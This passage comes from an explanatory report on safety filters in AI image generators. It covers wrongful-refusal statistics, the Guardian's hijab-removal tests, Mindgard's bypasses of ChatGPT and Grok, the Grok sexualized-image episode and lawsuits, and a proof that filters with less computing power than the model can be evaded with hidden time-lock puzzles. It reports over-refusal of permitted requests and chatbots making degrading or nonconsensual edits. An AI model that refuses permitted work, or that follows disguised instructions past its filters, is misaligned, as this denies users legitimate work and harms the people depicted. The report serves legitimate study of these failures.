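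The Guardian then used AI-generated pictures to test whether popular chatbots would make the same kind of edit, and published the results on October 1. Young (2026) summarized them the same day in *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests*. A dash in the table means the published accounts give no result.

| Item to remove | ChatGPT | Grok | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijab | Removed | Removed | Refused, then removed after a rewording |
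| Dress | Refused | Refused | – |
| Sikh turban | Removed | – | Refused, then removed after a rewording |
| Nun's habit | Removed | – | Removed |

The Guardian also asked Anthropic's Claude, which can't edit images. Claude replied that it wouldn't remove a real woman's hijab even if it could, whatever the user's intent.

ChatGPT and Grok seem to have applied a rule against sexual exposure. ChatGPT explained that removing a dress would expose the body, whereas removing a hijab only changes a head covering. Grok called the hijab edit a "relatively straightforward clothing/hair change." Grok refused to remove the dress but offered to replace it with underwear, so even its protection against sexual exposure was weak. When the reporter pressed ChatGPT, it acknowledged that exposing a woman's hair "can be a meaningful violation of privacy or religious practice."

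A chatbot writes such explanations after the refusal, and they may not describe the check that caused it. But they fit the results and the history of these rules. SmarterArticles traces the rules to laws and platform policies against intimate images made or shared without consent. In an earlier test by Reuters, reported by The Independent, ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined to make sexualized edits of people's photographs and typically warned about consent. In the Guardian's test, concerns about consent didn't stop ChatGPT from removing a hijab.

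Eviane Leidig of the Center for the Study of Organized Hate told the Guardian that removing a Muslim woman's veil "may not be distinctly violative [of platform rules] but it's still harmful." She objects that the rules equate harm with nudity, when an edit can also humiliate a woman by overriding her religious choice. There is some evidence that people use image generators this way. WIRED reviewed 500 images that Grok made in January 2026 and found that in about 5% of them, users had prompted it to remove religious or cultural clothing from a woman or add it. That is only about 25 images, covering both kinds of edit.

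ChatGPT and Grok seem to have had no rule that clearly covered the hijab, but Gemini had a relevant rule and applied it inconsistently. It first objected that it couldn't alter real people's appearance without their consent. But the woman wasn't real, and Gemini dropped the objection when the reporter asked instead for a general change to her cultural appearance. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) points out that Gemini then removed a nun's habit, although it had refused to remove the hijab partly because it would have to guess what lay underneath.

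This was a small journalistic test, and chatbots' answers vary between attempts, so it can't show how often these products make such edits. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) also stresses that the pictures were AI-generated, so the products might treat a real woman's photograph differently. The test is better evidence of gaps in the rules than of how much harm results.

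Adding the hijab to a list of protected clothes would not easily close the gap. A woman who no longer wears one might want to update an old photograph of herself, and under its stated position, Claude would refuse her. Her consent to the edit is what matters. Google's policy already prohibits content that violates other people's rights, including privacy, which could cover an edit made without her consent. As with a cloned voice, though, evidence of her consent has to come from outside the file.

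One way to get consent is to have people opt in beforehand. At launch, OpenAI's Sora 2 blocked videos of real people unless those people had opted in through a feature called cameo, which let them control the use of their likeness. This works for users who sign up, but a passerby in someone else's photograph has no account through which to opt in or out.

### What counts as a wrongful refusal

A wrongful refusal is the refusal of a request that the policy permits. The wrongful-refusal rate is

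wrongful-refusal rate = permitted requests refused ÷ all permitted requests

To calculate the rate of wrongful refusals, someone has to decide which requests the policy permits. This is easy for a request like a birthday card, but if the policy doesn't settle whether a request is allowed, a refusal can't be called right or wrong, so researchers usually write their own standard, which may differ from the provider's.

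In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this kind for image generators. They used a Google language model to write prompts that sound dangerous but ask for something harmless, such as an exaggerated description of violence. They discarded prompts that the model judged harmful and checked a sample by hand. In every category, people agreed that more than 92% of the prompts the model had passed were harmless. The final set has 4,600 prompts in nine categories, including privacy, copyright, violence and sexual content.

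The researchers tested five systems on up to 1,800 of these prompts and on 1,785 harmful counterparts. DALL·E 3 appears twice because they tested both the version for developers and the one in ChatGPT.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| DALL·E 3 for developers | 18.5% | 57.2% |
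| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Systems that were safer on the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Cheng and colleagues describe this as a fundamental trade-off, but in their own results the developer version of DALL·E 3 refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones than Imagen 3 or FLUX. A better filter can therefore improve both refusal rates, and the trade-off applies mainly once a provider has chosen its filter and can adjust only the threshold.

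In one category, illegal activities, two systems refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones, and FLUX refused 72.5% and 58.4%. The harmless prompts often placed a crime in a video game, and the filters may have reacted to the name of the crime regardless of the setting. If so, making them stricter would mostly block more harmless requests, such as those from game designers.

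These percentages are far higher than an ordinary user would experience. Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon, often refused, so the set consists of hard cases. They also ran FLUX at its strictest setting. They applied one standard to every company, assuming, for example, that using copyrighted material for teaching is acceptable. If a provider prohibits that use, its refusal follows its policy and isn't wrongful. The "harmless" prompts also led to pictures that three AI judges rated harmful between 5% and 11% of the time, depending on the system.

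Rewriting the prompt can prevent a refusal without giving users what they asked for. When the researchers had a language model reword the harmless prompts about illegal activities, ChatGPT's refusal rate fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. The drop in refusals therefore overstates the improvement. *SafeEditor* (2025) proposes editing a picture that seems unsafe instead of withholding it. If the filter was wrong, the user still gets a picture, though perhaps with an unnecessary change.

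The systems OVERT tested are now old, but newer work suggests that the problem remains. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) describes a filter that stops unsafe pictures while the generator is still making them, and uses OVERT to test it. The paper acknowledges that the filter still blocks harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, particularly on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of stereotypes, found large differences in how often current products failed to return an image. The researchers requested 5,493 images of everyday scenes, such as a person sprinting on a track, without mentioning race, gender or religion. GPT Image 2 returned no image for 0.3% of requests, and Nano Banana 2 for 21.2%. Most of the missing images came from prompts based on stereotypes about race, religion and professions. The study wasn't designed to measure refusals,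 and some failures may have had technical causes. But technical faults alone would probably not concentrate in those subjects, so Nano Banana 2 seems to have refused many harmless scenes because they were close to sensitive ones.

### What providers report

OpenAI has published wrongful-refusal rates for some of its products. In its 2025 tests of 4o image generation, the rate varied widely with the type of prompt, even though all safeguards were on each time. It was 14.4% in the test described earlier, which used prompts from people trying to break the system, 17.0% on similar prompts written by software, and 0.7% on prompts meant to reflect real use. Quoting only one of these figures could make the product seem much too strict or almost free of wrongful refusals.

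The chat model increased wrongful refusals most where context matters most. For violent, abusive or hateful pictures, it cut prohibited output from 8.6% to 4.8% but raised wrongful refusals from 8.3% to 20.5%. For erotic pictures, prohibited output fell from 2.9% to 2.1% and wrongful refusals rose from 8.8% to 11.6%. Rules about violence and hate have more exceptions (OpenAI permits hateful symbols in educational settings, for instance), which may explain why the chat model made more mistakes there.

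For Sora 2, OpenAI reported wrongful block rates ranging from 0.9% for extremism and hate to 5.4% for self-harm. Self-harm also had the highest share of unsafe content blocked, 99.7%, which suggests that OpenAI deliberately accepted more false alarms in that category. The tests used prompts from people trying to get past the safeguards, so the rates don't represent everyday use.

The cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 give no wrongful-refusal rate. They report how many prohibited pictures got through, and a system that refused every request would score perfectly on that measure. In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *API Issue*, a developer complained that the developer version of GPT-Image-2 repeatedly blocked pictures that ChatGPT would make, even at the lower moderation setting. This is one person's experience, and without a published rate nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it is typical.

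### One million requests

As the earlier million-picture example showed, even a 2% wrongful-refusal rate affects many people when violations are rare. A similar invented example shows how likely a refusal is to be correct and what drawbacks a stricter filter would have. Suppose 0.1% of one million requests break the policy, and the filter has 95% recall and wrongly refuses 2% of permitted requests.

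| | Refused | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 requests that break the policy | 950 | 50 |
| 999,000 permitted requests | 19,980 | 979,020 |

About 4.5% of the filter's refusals are correct (950 of 20,930), so a refused request most likely broke no rule. If the wrongful-refusal rate were 0.7%, the figure OpenAI reported for realistic prompts, the filter would still refuse 6,993 permitted requests.

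Now suppose the provider makes the filter stricter, which raises its recall to 99% and its wrongful-refusal rate to 3%. The filter stops 40 more violations but refuses 9,990 more permitted requests, or about 250 for each extra violation stopped. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the violation. Most people would probably accept 250 wrongful refusals to prevent one sexual deepfake of a schoolteacher, but not to prevent one unauthorized drawing of a cartoon character. A provider therefore has good reason to set a different threshold for each category of violation.

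### How strict the defaults should be

The case for strict defaults rests mainly on who is harmed by a mistake. A user who gets a wrongful refusal can rephrase the request or use another tool. A woman in an altered photograph didn't choose to take part, and she may be unable to remove the picture once it has spread. Defaults matter because most people never change them, and because a product that makes abuse easy attracts people who would not have looked for special software. This argument is strong for edits of real people but weaker for fictional scenes, where there may be no victim. It also depends on stricter filters refusing the right things, which wasn't true of OVERT's prompts about illegal activities.

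People who value artistic and political expression object that wrongful refusals affect some kinds of request more than others. A filter that refuses 2% of all permitted requests might refuse almost none of the birthday cards and half of the political cartoons. The instruction that stopped every attack in Choi and colleagues' study of political images also made the model refuse harmless political requests, in some cases all of them. OpenAI took this concern seriously in 2025 when it said it wanted to maximize creative freedom and would learn from real use where to draw difficult lines, but other people may be harmed while it learns. Its opt-out for public figures could protect an actor from humiliating pictures, but it could also let a politician opt out of satire.

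A third view is that adults who have proved their age should be able to choose looser settings. Providers already set tighter rules for younger users, as OpenAI does for those it believes are under 18. Knowing the audience would also settle some of the cases that Lu and colleagues marked as undecided. Refusing an adult who wants a gory picture of an invented monster for a horror novel seems to protect no one.

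But a verified adult can still request a degrading picture of a colleague or a fake photograph of a riot, so looser settings make most sense for fictional content, and proof of age is a weak reason to allow edits of real people. Verification also requires users to hand over identity documents or let software estimate their age. The documents can leak, the estimates can be wrong, and some adults will prefer to put up with the refusals.

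## Repair after failure: ChatGPT and Grok in 2026

When people find a way to make harmful pictures, the provider has to work out what went wrong before it can repair the system. Each of the three possible faults needs a different repair.

| Fault | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | The policy doesn't prohibit the picture | Write a rule, then enforce it |
| Unenforced rule | The policy prohibits the picture, but the filters let even plain requests through | Add a filter, or extend it to every product |
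| Bypass | A filter blocks plain requests, but a disguised one gets past it | Improve the filter, then test it on variations |

An outsider can often identify the fault by making a plain request. If the system refuses it but accepts a disguised version, the fault is that the filter can be bypassed. If the system accepts the plain request, the written policy should show whether a rule prohibited it.

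A repair can also be incomplete. A provider might block the exact prompt that researchers reported but not a slightly different one, or fix its social media chatbot but not its website. In 2026, the first problem arose with OpenAI's ChatGPT and the second with Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI.

### Mindgard's reports on ChatGPT

On January 1, 2026, the British AI security company Mindgard found that it could get ChatGPT to make images of real and invented people in sexualized positions. It told OpenAI on January 28 and published the finding on February 19, according to the timeline in Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026).

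Mindgard reported a second problem to OpenAI in May. ChatGPT had produced gory and sexualized pictures of invented adults, though the user had not asked for gore or sexual content. The researchers received only an automated reply. The BBC's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, published in June, reports that they believe OpenAI tried to block the prompt, but that they easily got around the block.

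After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt" and that it had several layers of protection against prohibited images. Mindgard then made further small changes to the prompt and still got disturbing pictures. The BBC published a redacted version of a picture that Mindgard made after OpenAI said it had dealt with the prompt.

Mindgard said it had also found a way around OpenAI's earlier repair. OpenAI had said it had fixed the method for making nude images of real people, but Mindgard's researchers told the BBC that a different approach still worked and showed it a new image.

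Both ChatGPT problems were bypasses of filters that OpenAI had in place to enforce its policies against sexual violence and nonconsensual intimate images. In the second case, the user's prompt didn't request prohibited content, so a prompt filter had little to detect. An output filter had a better chance of catching the violation, because the blood or nudity was visible in the finished picture.

Some of the pictures would have been hard for any filter to judge. One showed a frightened, clothed woman tied up, and a still from a thriller could look much the same. OpenAI's guidance for ChatGPT rules out erotica and extreme gore but makes exceptions for news, art and other settings where sensitive content is appropriate.

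Mindgard's results show that the repairs were incomplete, but the published accounts don't give the number of attempts before or after each repair, so the size of the improvement is unknown. If a prompt had worked half the time and its replacement worked once in 200 tries, the repair would have helped a great deal, yet the researchers would still have a new picture to show a reporter. Mindgard also sells this kind of testing, so it benefits from the attention. But the BBC saw some of the images and how the researchers obtained them, so Mindgard probably didn't invent the problem.

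The episode also suggests that OpenAI was slow to act on outside reports. Malwarebytes, a security company, wrote that OpenAI had apparently not answered Mindgard's May report by June 22, although it had answered the BBC. A provider can't reliably fix faults if the people who find them need a journalist's help to get a response.

### A similar request on Grok

In July, Mindgard told the news site Axios that the technique also worked on Grok, which produced images of nude women and bloody body parts with little or no instruction. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* describes a video of the researchers' demonstration. When Axios tried the prompt itself, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts could eventually succeed. This is plausible because these systems' answers to the same prompt vary, but neither Mindgard nor Axios published a success rate.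 Grok's developer did not respond to Axios.

It is less clear that the technique bypassed Grok's restrictions, because Musk has said that Grok is supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults. Grok's terms of service also warn users that some responses may involve sexual situations or violence. A nude picture of an invented woman could therefore break OpenAI's rules but comply with Grok's. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that someone could adapt the technique to make deepfakes (realistic fake images) of real people. Those would be a clearer violation, but Axios did not report that anyone had tested this on Grok.

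### Three million images in eleven days

Grok had already failed on a much larger scale. On December 23 and 24, 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the social network X, including pictures other people had posted. Users could also ask Grok's account on X to edit a photograph, and it would post the result publicly. Many users asked it to undress women in photographs.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualized images between December 29 and January 8. About 23,000 of these appeared to show children. The CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had made in that period. It counted the sexualized ones and scaled up:

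estimated total = sexualized images in sample ÷ 20,000 × all images

The sample contained 12,995 sexualized images, including 101 of people who appeared to be children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* and the New York Times. Each sampled image represents about 231 images, which gives totals of 3,002,712 sexualized images and 23,338 of people who appeared to be children.

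The sample is large enough that the 95% confidence interval for the main estimate extends only about 30,000 images either side of three million. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on 101 images, and chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition of "sexualized" matters more than sampling error. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the CCDH counted realistic pictures of people in sexual positions and of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. It found them with an AI tool that may have made mistakes. People also reviewed the images that appeared to show children, according to Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images*. The CCDH did not examine the prompts, so its total of three million combines altered photographs of real people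 with pictures of invented ones and is not an estimate of how many images Grok made without someone's consent.

In a separate analysis for the New York Times, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted over nine days were sexualized images of women. They used AI models to examine 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. Both estimates are in the millions, but theirs is lower, partly because it leaves out men and children and covers fewer days.

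### Whether Grok had a rule to enforce

Grok's developer had an acceptable use policy that prohibited sexualizing children and depicting people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner." Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) noted on January 2 that Grok appeared to be breaking the rule about children.

X and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that "adversarial users" had used innocent-looking words to get around the safeguards, which included filters on prompts and images and a database of known abuse images. Such a database can catch copies, but it won't contain newly generated pictures. The Commissioner (2026) concluded in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (Canada's privacy law for businesses) that the safeguards were insufficient and that the companies had not properly assessed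 the risks before launch. In its own assessment, xAI had rated the risk from occasional sexualized deepfakes as "low."

Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that simple, direct requests to undress someone had worked. Many users therefore didn't need to disguise their requests, though some probably did. So for pornographic pictures of real people and sexualized pictures of children, the main fault was that the rule against them wasn't enforced.

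There may have been no rule against many of the other images. A ban on pornographic depictions doesn't clearly cover an edit that puts a woman in a bikini, even if she finds it humiliating. The Guardian's test of religious dress raised the same problem, that an image can be degrading without nudity. A better pornography filter would not have blocked the bikini edits, so X first had to decide to prohibit them.

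### What the January restrictions changed

X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that they began investigating on December 28. They introduced their first technical restrictions on January 8. The CCDH's estimate of three million images covers eleven days that fall almost exactly between those dates, so Grok made nearly all of those images after the companies knew there was a problem. The commissioner found this response too slow.

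On January 8, xAI stopped Grok's public account from answering requests for sexualized deepfakes and limited its image generation to paying users. The separate Grok app still let people make images without a subscription, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), published the next day.

On January 14, X announced that the public account would no longer edit pictures to show real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. This filled the gap in the rules, at least for that account. X also blocked users from generating such pictures through Grok on X, but only where they were illegal. This block did not depend on whether the person in the picture had agreed.

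The restrictions had a large effect on the public account. AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, had found that about half of the images in a sample of 20,000 from December 25 to January 1 showed people in minimal clothing. By January 13 and 14, the share had fallen below 10%, according to the group's *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). The later sample covers at most a day after the January 14 announcement, so the measures from January 8 probably account for most of the fall. The effect of the filters can't be separated from that of the subscription requirement, which removed many users and may have changed what the rest asked for.

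Even on X, the filter was narrow. Conger and colleagues found that the Grok account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The ban gave bikinis as an example of revealing clothing, and the filter seems to have blocked them more reliably than other revealing clothes.

The repair was much weaker on the Grok app and website. The companies told the Canadian commissioner that they had extended the same protections to both on January 14. But on January 22, Conger and colleagues reported that the restrictions covered neither, and that users could still make sexual content there in private. AI Forensics also found that the app and website produced far more explicit images than the Grok account on X. Either xAI had not fully applied the protections there, or the protections didn't work.

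Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok's private chat by uploading photographs of themselves in ordinary clothes and asking for sexualized versions. In many cases, they told Grok that the person pictured was vulnerable or would be humiliated. From January 14 to 16, Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests (82%), according to dev.ua, a news site that summarized the test. In a second round, it fulfilled 29 of 43 (67%), according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk's Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*, while systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused similar requests.

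With so few requests, the drop from 82% to 67% could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that plain requests still worked most of the time, even when reporters told Grok about the harm. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* noted that Grok's public account was no longer producing the same flood of images. The rule was now enforced effectively in the most visible part of the product, but little in private chats.

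A filter on new images does not remove existing ones. On January 15, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. Engadget reported that some images stayed available through direct links even after X removed the posts containing them.

### What remained by June

In March, X told the Canadian commissioner that its changes had reduced "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner objected that X hadn't given the total, so nobody could tell how many violations remained. xAI gave no figures for the separate Grok app and website.

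This claim of a reduction by half can't be compared directly with the much larger fall that AI Forensics found, because AI Forensics measured the share of images that showed people in minimal clothing, while X counted violations of its own rules. The two periods may also differ.

By the time the commissioner published the findings on June 11, the companies had added more protections. They had improved their detection of images of minors and of requests to alter clothing, and had stopped nonpaying users from making pictures or videos in the main image section of the Grok app. They were also testing a filter that considers a prompt's context. The commissioner welcomed these changes but said the companies had not shown that they worked, and left the case unresolved.

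The commissioner had recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image generator until they could show that its safeguards were sufficient. The companies disagreed with the findings, said they were taking all reasonable steps, and refused to suspend it. But they agreed to annual independent third-party audits, with statistics on how effective the safeguards were. Those audits could supply the before-and-after figures that neither X nor OpenAI has published for its repairs.

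Also in June, WIRED looked through hundreds of public links to images and videos on Grok's website. Social Media Today quotes its finding that dozens of the links led to sexualized material, some of it made without the subject's consent. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that the material showed celebrities and a politician, and that some of it was photorealistic. X and xAI didn't answer WIRED's questions but removed the material soon afterward.

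This was a failure to find and remove prohibited material, and possibly also to stop new material. The website hides when each image was made, so some could predate the January restrictions, but some had appeared on X only days before WIRED's report. WIRED didn't take a random sample, so "dozens of hundreds" can't be used to estimate how common such images were.

By then, the problem seems to have changed for some requests: a rule that had not been enforced now was, and users were trying to bypass it. WIRED found that users often relied on indirect descriptions instead of explicit words to get past Grok's filters, which suggests that plain requests had become less reliable. Researchers told WIRED that the filters added since January appeared to have reduced the number of images showing real people undressed. Users of deepfake forums were complaining about stricter moderation, which is further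 evidence that it was having some effect.

Grok was still more permissive than its competitors. WIRED reported that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked the problematic prompts it tried, while Google's Gemini rejected one but made an image for another. Henry Ajder, a deepfake researcher, told WIRED that the changes to Grok had not brought it up to the standard of other mainstream tools.

### The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits

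On November 23, Virginia and Oregon filed separate but similar lawsuits against several of Musk's companies under state consumer protection laws. The defendants include X, SpaceX and SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), formerly xAI. No court had decided either case as of December 2, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026).

Virginia alleges that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards to attract users. It cites xAI's published instructions for Grok, which it says told the chatbot to "assume good intent" and placed few restrictions on sexual content. It also alleges that limiting image generation to subscribers merely made the abuse profitable, and that the companies were slow to act when users openly traded prompts to get around Grok's limits. Rankin (2026) reported these claims for the Associated Press in *States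 sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*.

If Virginia is right, the lack of enforcement was a business decision, not an oversight. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, made a similar accusation in a statement quoted in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Neither state has proved this, and the Canadian commissioner's finding that the companies failed to assess the risks doesn't show that they wanted the result.

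Virginia also alleges that X misled people in January about its restrictions on editing pictures of real people, because users could still make such pictures through the separate Grok app and website. The part of X's announcement that Kapoor quoted mentions only the Grok account and Grok on X. The court may therefore have to consider whether an ordinary reader would have understood that the restrictions did not cover other ways of using Grok.

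Oregon goes further by arguing that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. If a court agreed, a company could be liable for a weak filter even if it had never made a false statement about the filter.

SpaceXSI replied that sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. It said it quickly strengthened its safeguards after "bad actors" abused the image generator, and that it takes action against offending accounts and informs the police. The company is again describing the fault as a bypass, while the states say it decided not to enforce ordinary limits.

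Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each willful violation, any profits the companies made from the violations, and an order against further ones. The complaints rely heavily on investigations by news organizations, so they don't independently confirm what those organizations reported. Internal documents that emerge during the cases could be more informative, especially about what the companies knew before January 8.

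### Whether repairs last

There is better evidence that providers can stop known attacks. Kharlapenko and colleagues reproduced three older attacks, and all three failed on DALL·E 3. Older rewording methods also mostly failed in Choi and colleagues' test of political images. A method copied from an old paper will probably fail on a current product.

These results don't show that providers repaired each weakness after reading about it. Providers may have replaced the whole filter for other reasons, and some of the old methods failed because they removed the prohibited content along with the prohibited words. In either case, a user who tries the old method doesn't get the prohibited content. OpenAI built the safety system for ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September, on the same foundations as the one for Images 2.0 and added new safeguards. Mindgard ran its tests in June, before that release,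 so they don't show whether Mindgard's variations still work on the new version.

Both groups of researchers also designed new attacks that succeeded where the old ones had failed. Mindgard's researchers likewise changed their approach after each repair. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI evaluation expert not involved in Mindgard's work, described the process to the BBC as "a game of cat and mouse."

A repair is more likely to last if it blocks the prohibited result however users ask for it. In Kharlapenko and colleagues' experiment with FLUX.2, a stricter moderation threshold stopped two attacks even after the researchers retrained them against it. OpenAI could have achieved something similar by making its image filter stricter about gore, whatever the prompt. That would probably also have blocked some permitted war scenes and horror art, which may be why a provider would prefer to block a single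 prompt first.

Making a failure public doesn't guarantee a repair of either kind. In October, the Brennan Center for Justice, a US policy institute, repeated its spring tests, in which it had asked six image generators for election disinformation. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reported that only one company had made real safety improvements.

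## Can refusal keep up as generators improve?

Mindgard's researchers got past OpenAI's repairs to ChatGPT more than once in 2026. OpenAI may simply have made the repairs too narrow. A more pessimistic explanation is that refusal can't keep up with better generators, whatever the provider does. That argument has four premises:

1. Better generators understand more indirect requests.
2. A filter that uses less computing power than the generator must miss some prohibited requests.
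3. Users can always build something prohibited from permitted parts.
4. Users who get a refusal can switch to an open model, which anyone can download and run.

"Keeping up" can mean stopping every prohibited picture or stopping most people who try to make one. A provider might do the second without ever doing the first.

### Better generators understand more indirect requests

When an older generator takes a euphemism literally, it produces a harmless picture, so its poor understanding gives some accidental protection. Better generators lose that protection, and each bypass is potentially more harmful. OpenAI acknowledges that, without safeguards, the greater realism of ChatGPT Images 2.5 could allow more convincing deepfakes.

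White Circle later repeated its RISE test for nudity on newer generators, which did worse than the ones they replaced. RISE succeeded with 7.8% of prompts on GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, compared with 3.3% on GPT-Image-2. On Nano Banana 2.1 it succeeded with 20.7%, compared with 9.5% on Nano Banana 2.

If the retest also used about 500 prompts per generator, about 39 worked on GPT-Image-2.5-Flare and about 16 on its predecessor. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large if the prompts were independent. But RISE's prompts are variations on a few approaches, so one unusually good approach could account for many of the extra successes.

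Attacks can also improve while the generator stays the same. When Kharlapenko and colleagues trained a prompt-writing model on RISE's earlier attempts, its success rate on their own test system rose from 3.91% to 6.82%.

OpenAI's own figures suggest the opposite, but the sample is too small to be conclusive. On a fixed set of prompts designed to produce sexual content, OpenAI reports that 2.07% led to a violation that reached the user with ChatGPT Images 2.0, 1.04% with GPT-Image-2.5-Flare and 0.52% with GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst. Four, two and one violations in a set of 193 prompts would match those percentages. A fixed set also can't reveal weaknesses that nobody has thought of yet, whereas RISE searches for them. A new generator could therefore do better on OpenAI's test and still do worse on White Circle's.

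RISE's success rate for nudity fell with an earlier change of generator, the opposite of what happened in the retest. It was 13.3% on DALL·E 3 and about a quarter of that on the newer GPT-Image-2. Kharlapenko and colleagues also tried 2,048 prompts from DREAM, an earlier project that had attacked an old version of Stable Diffusion. About 0.8% of them worked on DALL·E 3 and none on GPT-Image-2. For self-injury and graphic violence, though, RISE did better on GPT-Image-2, with a different model writing the prompts. RISE's results don't establish a trend, because they come from a single attack and fell and then rose in one category but moved differently in others.

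The lack of progress that Ahmed and Doyle found on election images doesn't settle whether refusal can keep up, either. A generator can produce more of these images because the company has loosened its policy, even if the generator has become no better at interpreting prompts.

Generators will probably keep improving, but filters can improve too, because providers can use the same advances in language models to interpret a request before it reaches the generator. Whether bypasses become more common depends partly on how much computing power providers are willing to use for this step.

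### Why a cheaper filter can miss something

A filter runs on every request, so providers have good reason to make it smaller and faster than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference in computing power can leave a gap in the filter that no amount of training will close.

Their main proof is about language models and relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computing. In a well-known version from 1996, the key to the message is

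key = x^(2^t) mod N

Here N is the product of two large prime numbers, and "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to start with x and square it t times. Extra computers don't help much, because each squaring depends on the result of the one before. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut, so the puzzle is quick to make but takes as long to solve as the maker intended.

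In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful instruction in a puzzle that the language model has time to solve and the filter doesn't. The puzzle looks like a random number, which might seem suspicious in a prompt, so the attacker disguises it as ordinary text. A program that writes ordinary prompts makes random choices between words, and the attacker uses the puzzle to make those choices. The model recovers the puzzle from the wording, solves it and follows the instruction. The filter can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one, so it can't block such attacks without also refusing innocent requests.

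The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles have no general shortcut. Nobody has proved this, although it is a standard kind of assumption in cryptography.

More importantly, the theorem shows only that some language models have this weakness. Ball and colleagues designed the model in their proof to recover and solve hidden puzzles, and they acknowledge that its behavior may be contrived. There is no obvious reason to expect a commercial image generator to do the same. Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. In 2016, for example, an attacker stole more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had seemed purely theoretical.

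Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem and concludes that filter-based systems can always be bypassed. It also describes a more practical experiment, in which researchers disguised requests so that chatbots could decode them but the chatbots' filters couldn't. The method worked on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, so a capability gap between filter and model can create a weakness even when nobody has built the model to be vulnerable.

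These are all text systems. Filters have an advantage with image generators, because a conventional image generator uses most of its computing power to draw the picture, not to interpret the prompt. A filter can therefore use much less computing power than the generator and still interpret the prompt better. This advantage may shrink as providers add models that reason about a request before drawing it, but that reasoning can also prevent violations, as it did in the "thinking" mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0.

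Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for output filters. A model can produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This applies only when the harm is hard to recognize, as in their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They point out that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. Gore or nudity is usually visible in the finished picture. Nonconsensual images are a different problem because the filter has no information about whether the person consented, and more computing power won't provide it.

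Filters that rewrite prompts, as DALL·E 3's did, have the same problem. Ball and colleagues show that a hidden instruction can survive rewriting if it works like a robust watermark, a hidden pattern that remains in a text after editing. Their result assumes that such watermarks are possible.

### What a more capable filter would cost

A provider could avoid the main theorem by using a filter as powerful as the generator. Ball and colleagues object that the provider would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe, and that it could use the filter in place of the original model. The second objection is weaker for image generators, because a model that can judge pictures may not be able to draw them. The filter's safety is still a problem, but a provider can at least compare its verdicts with human labels.

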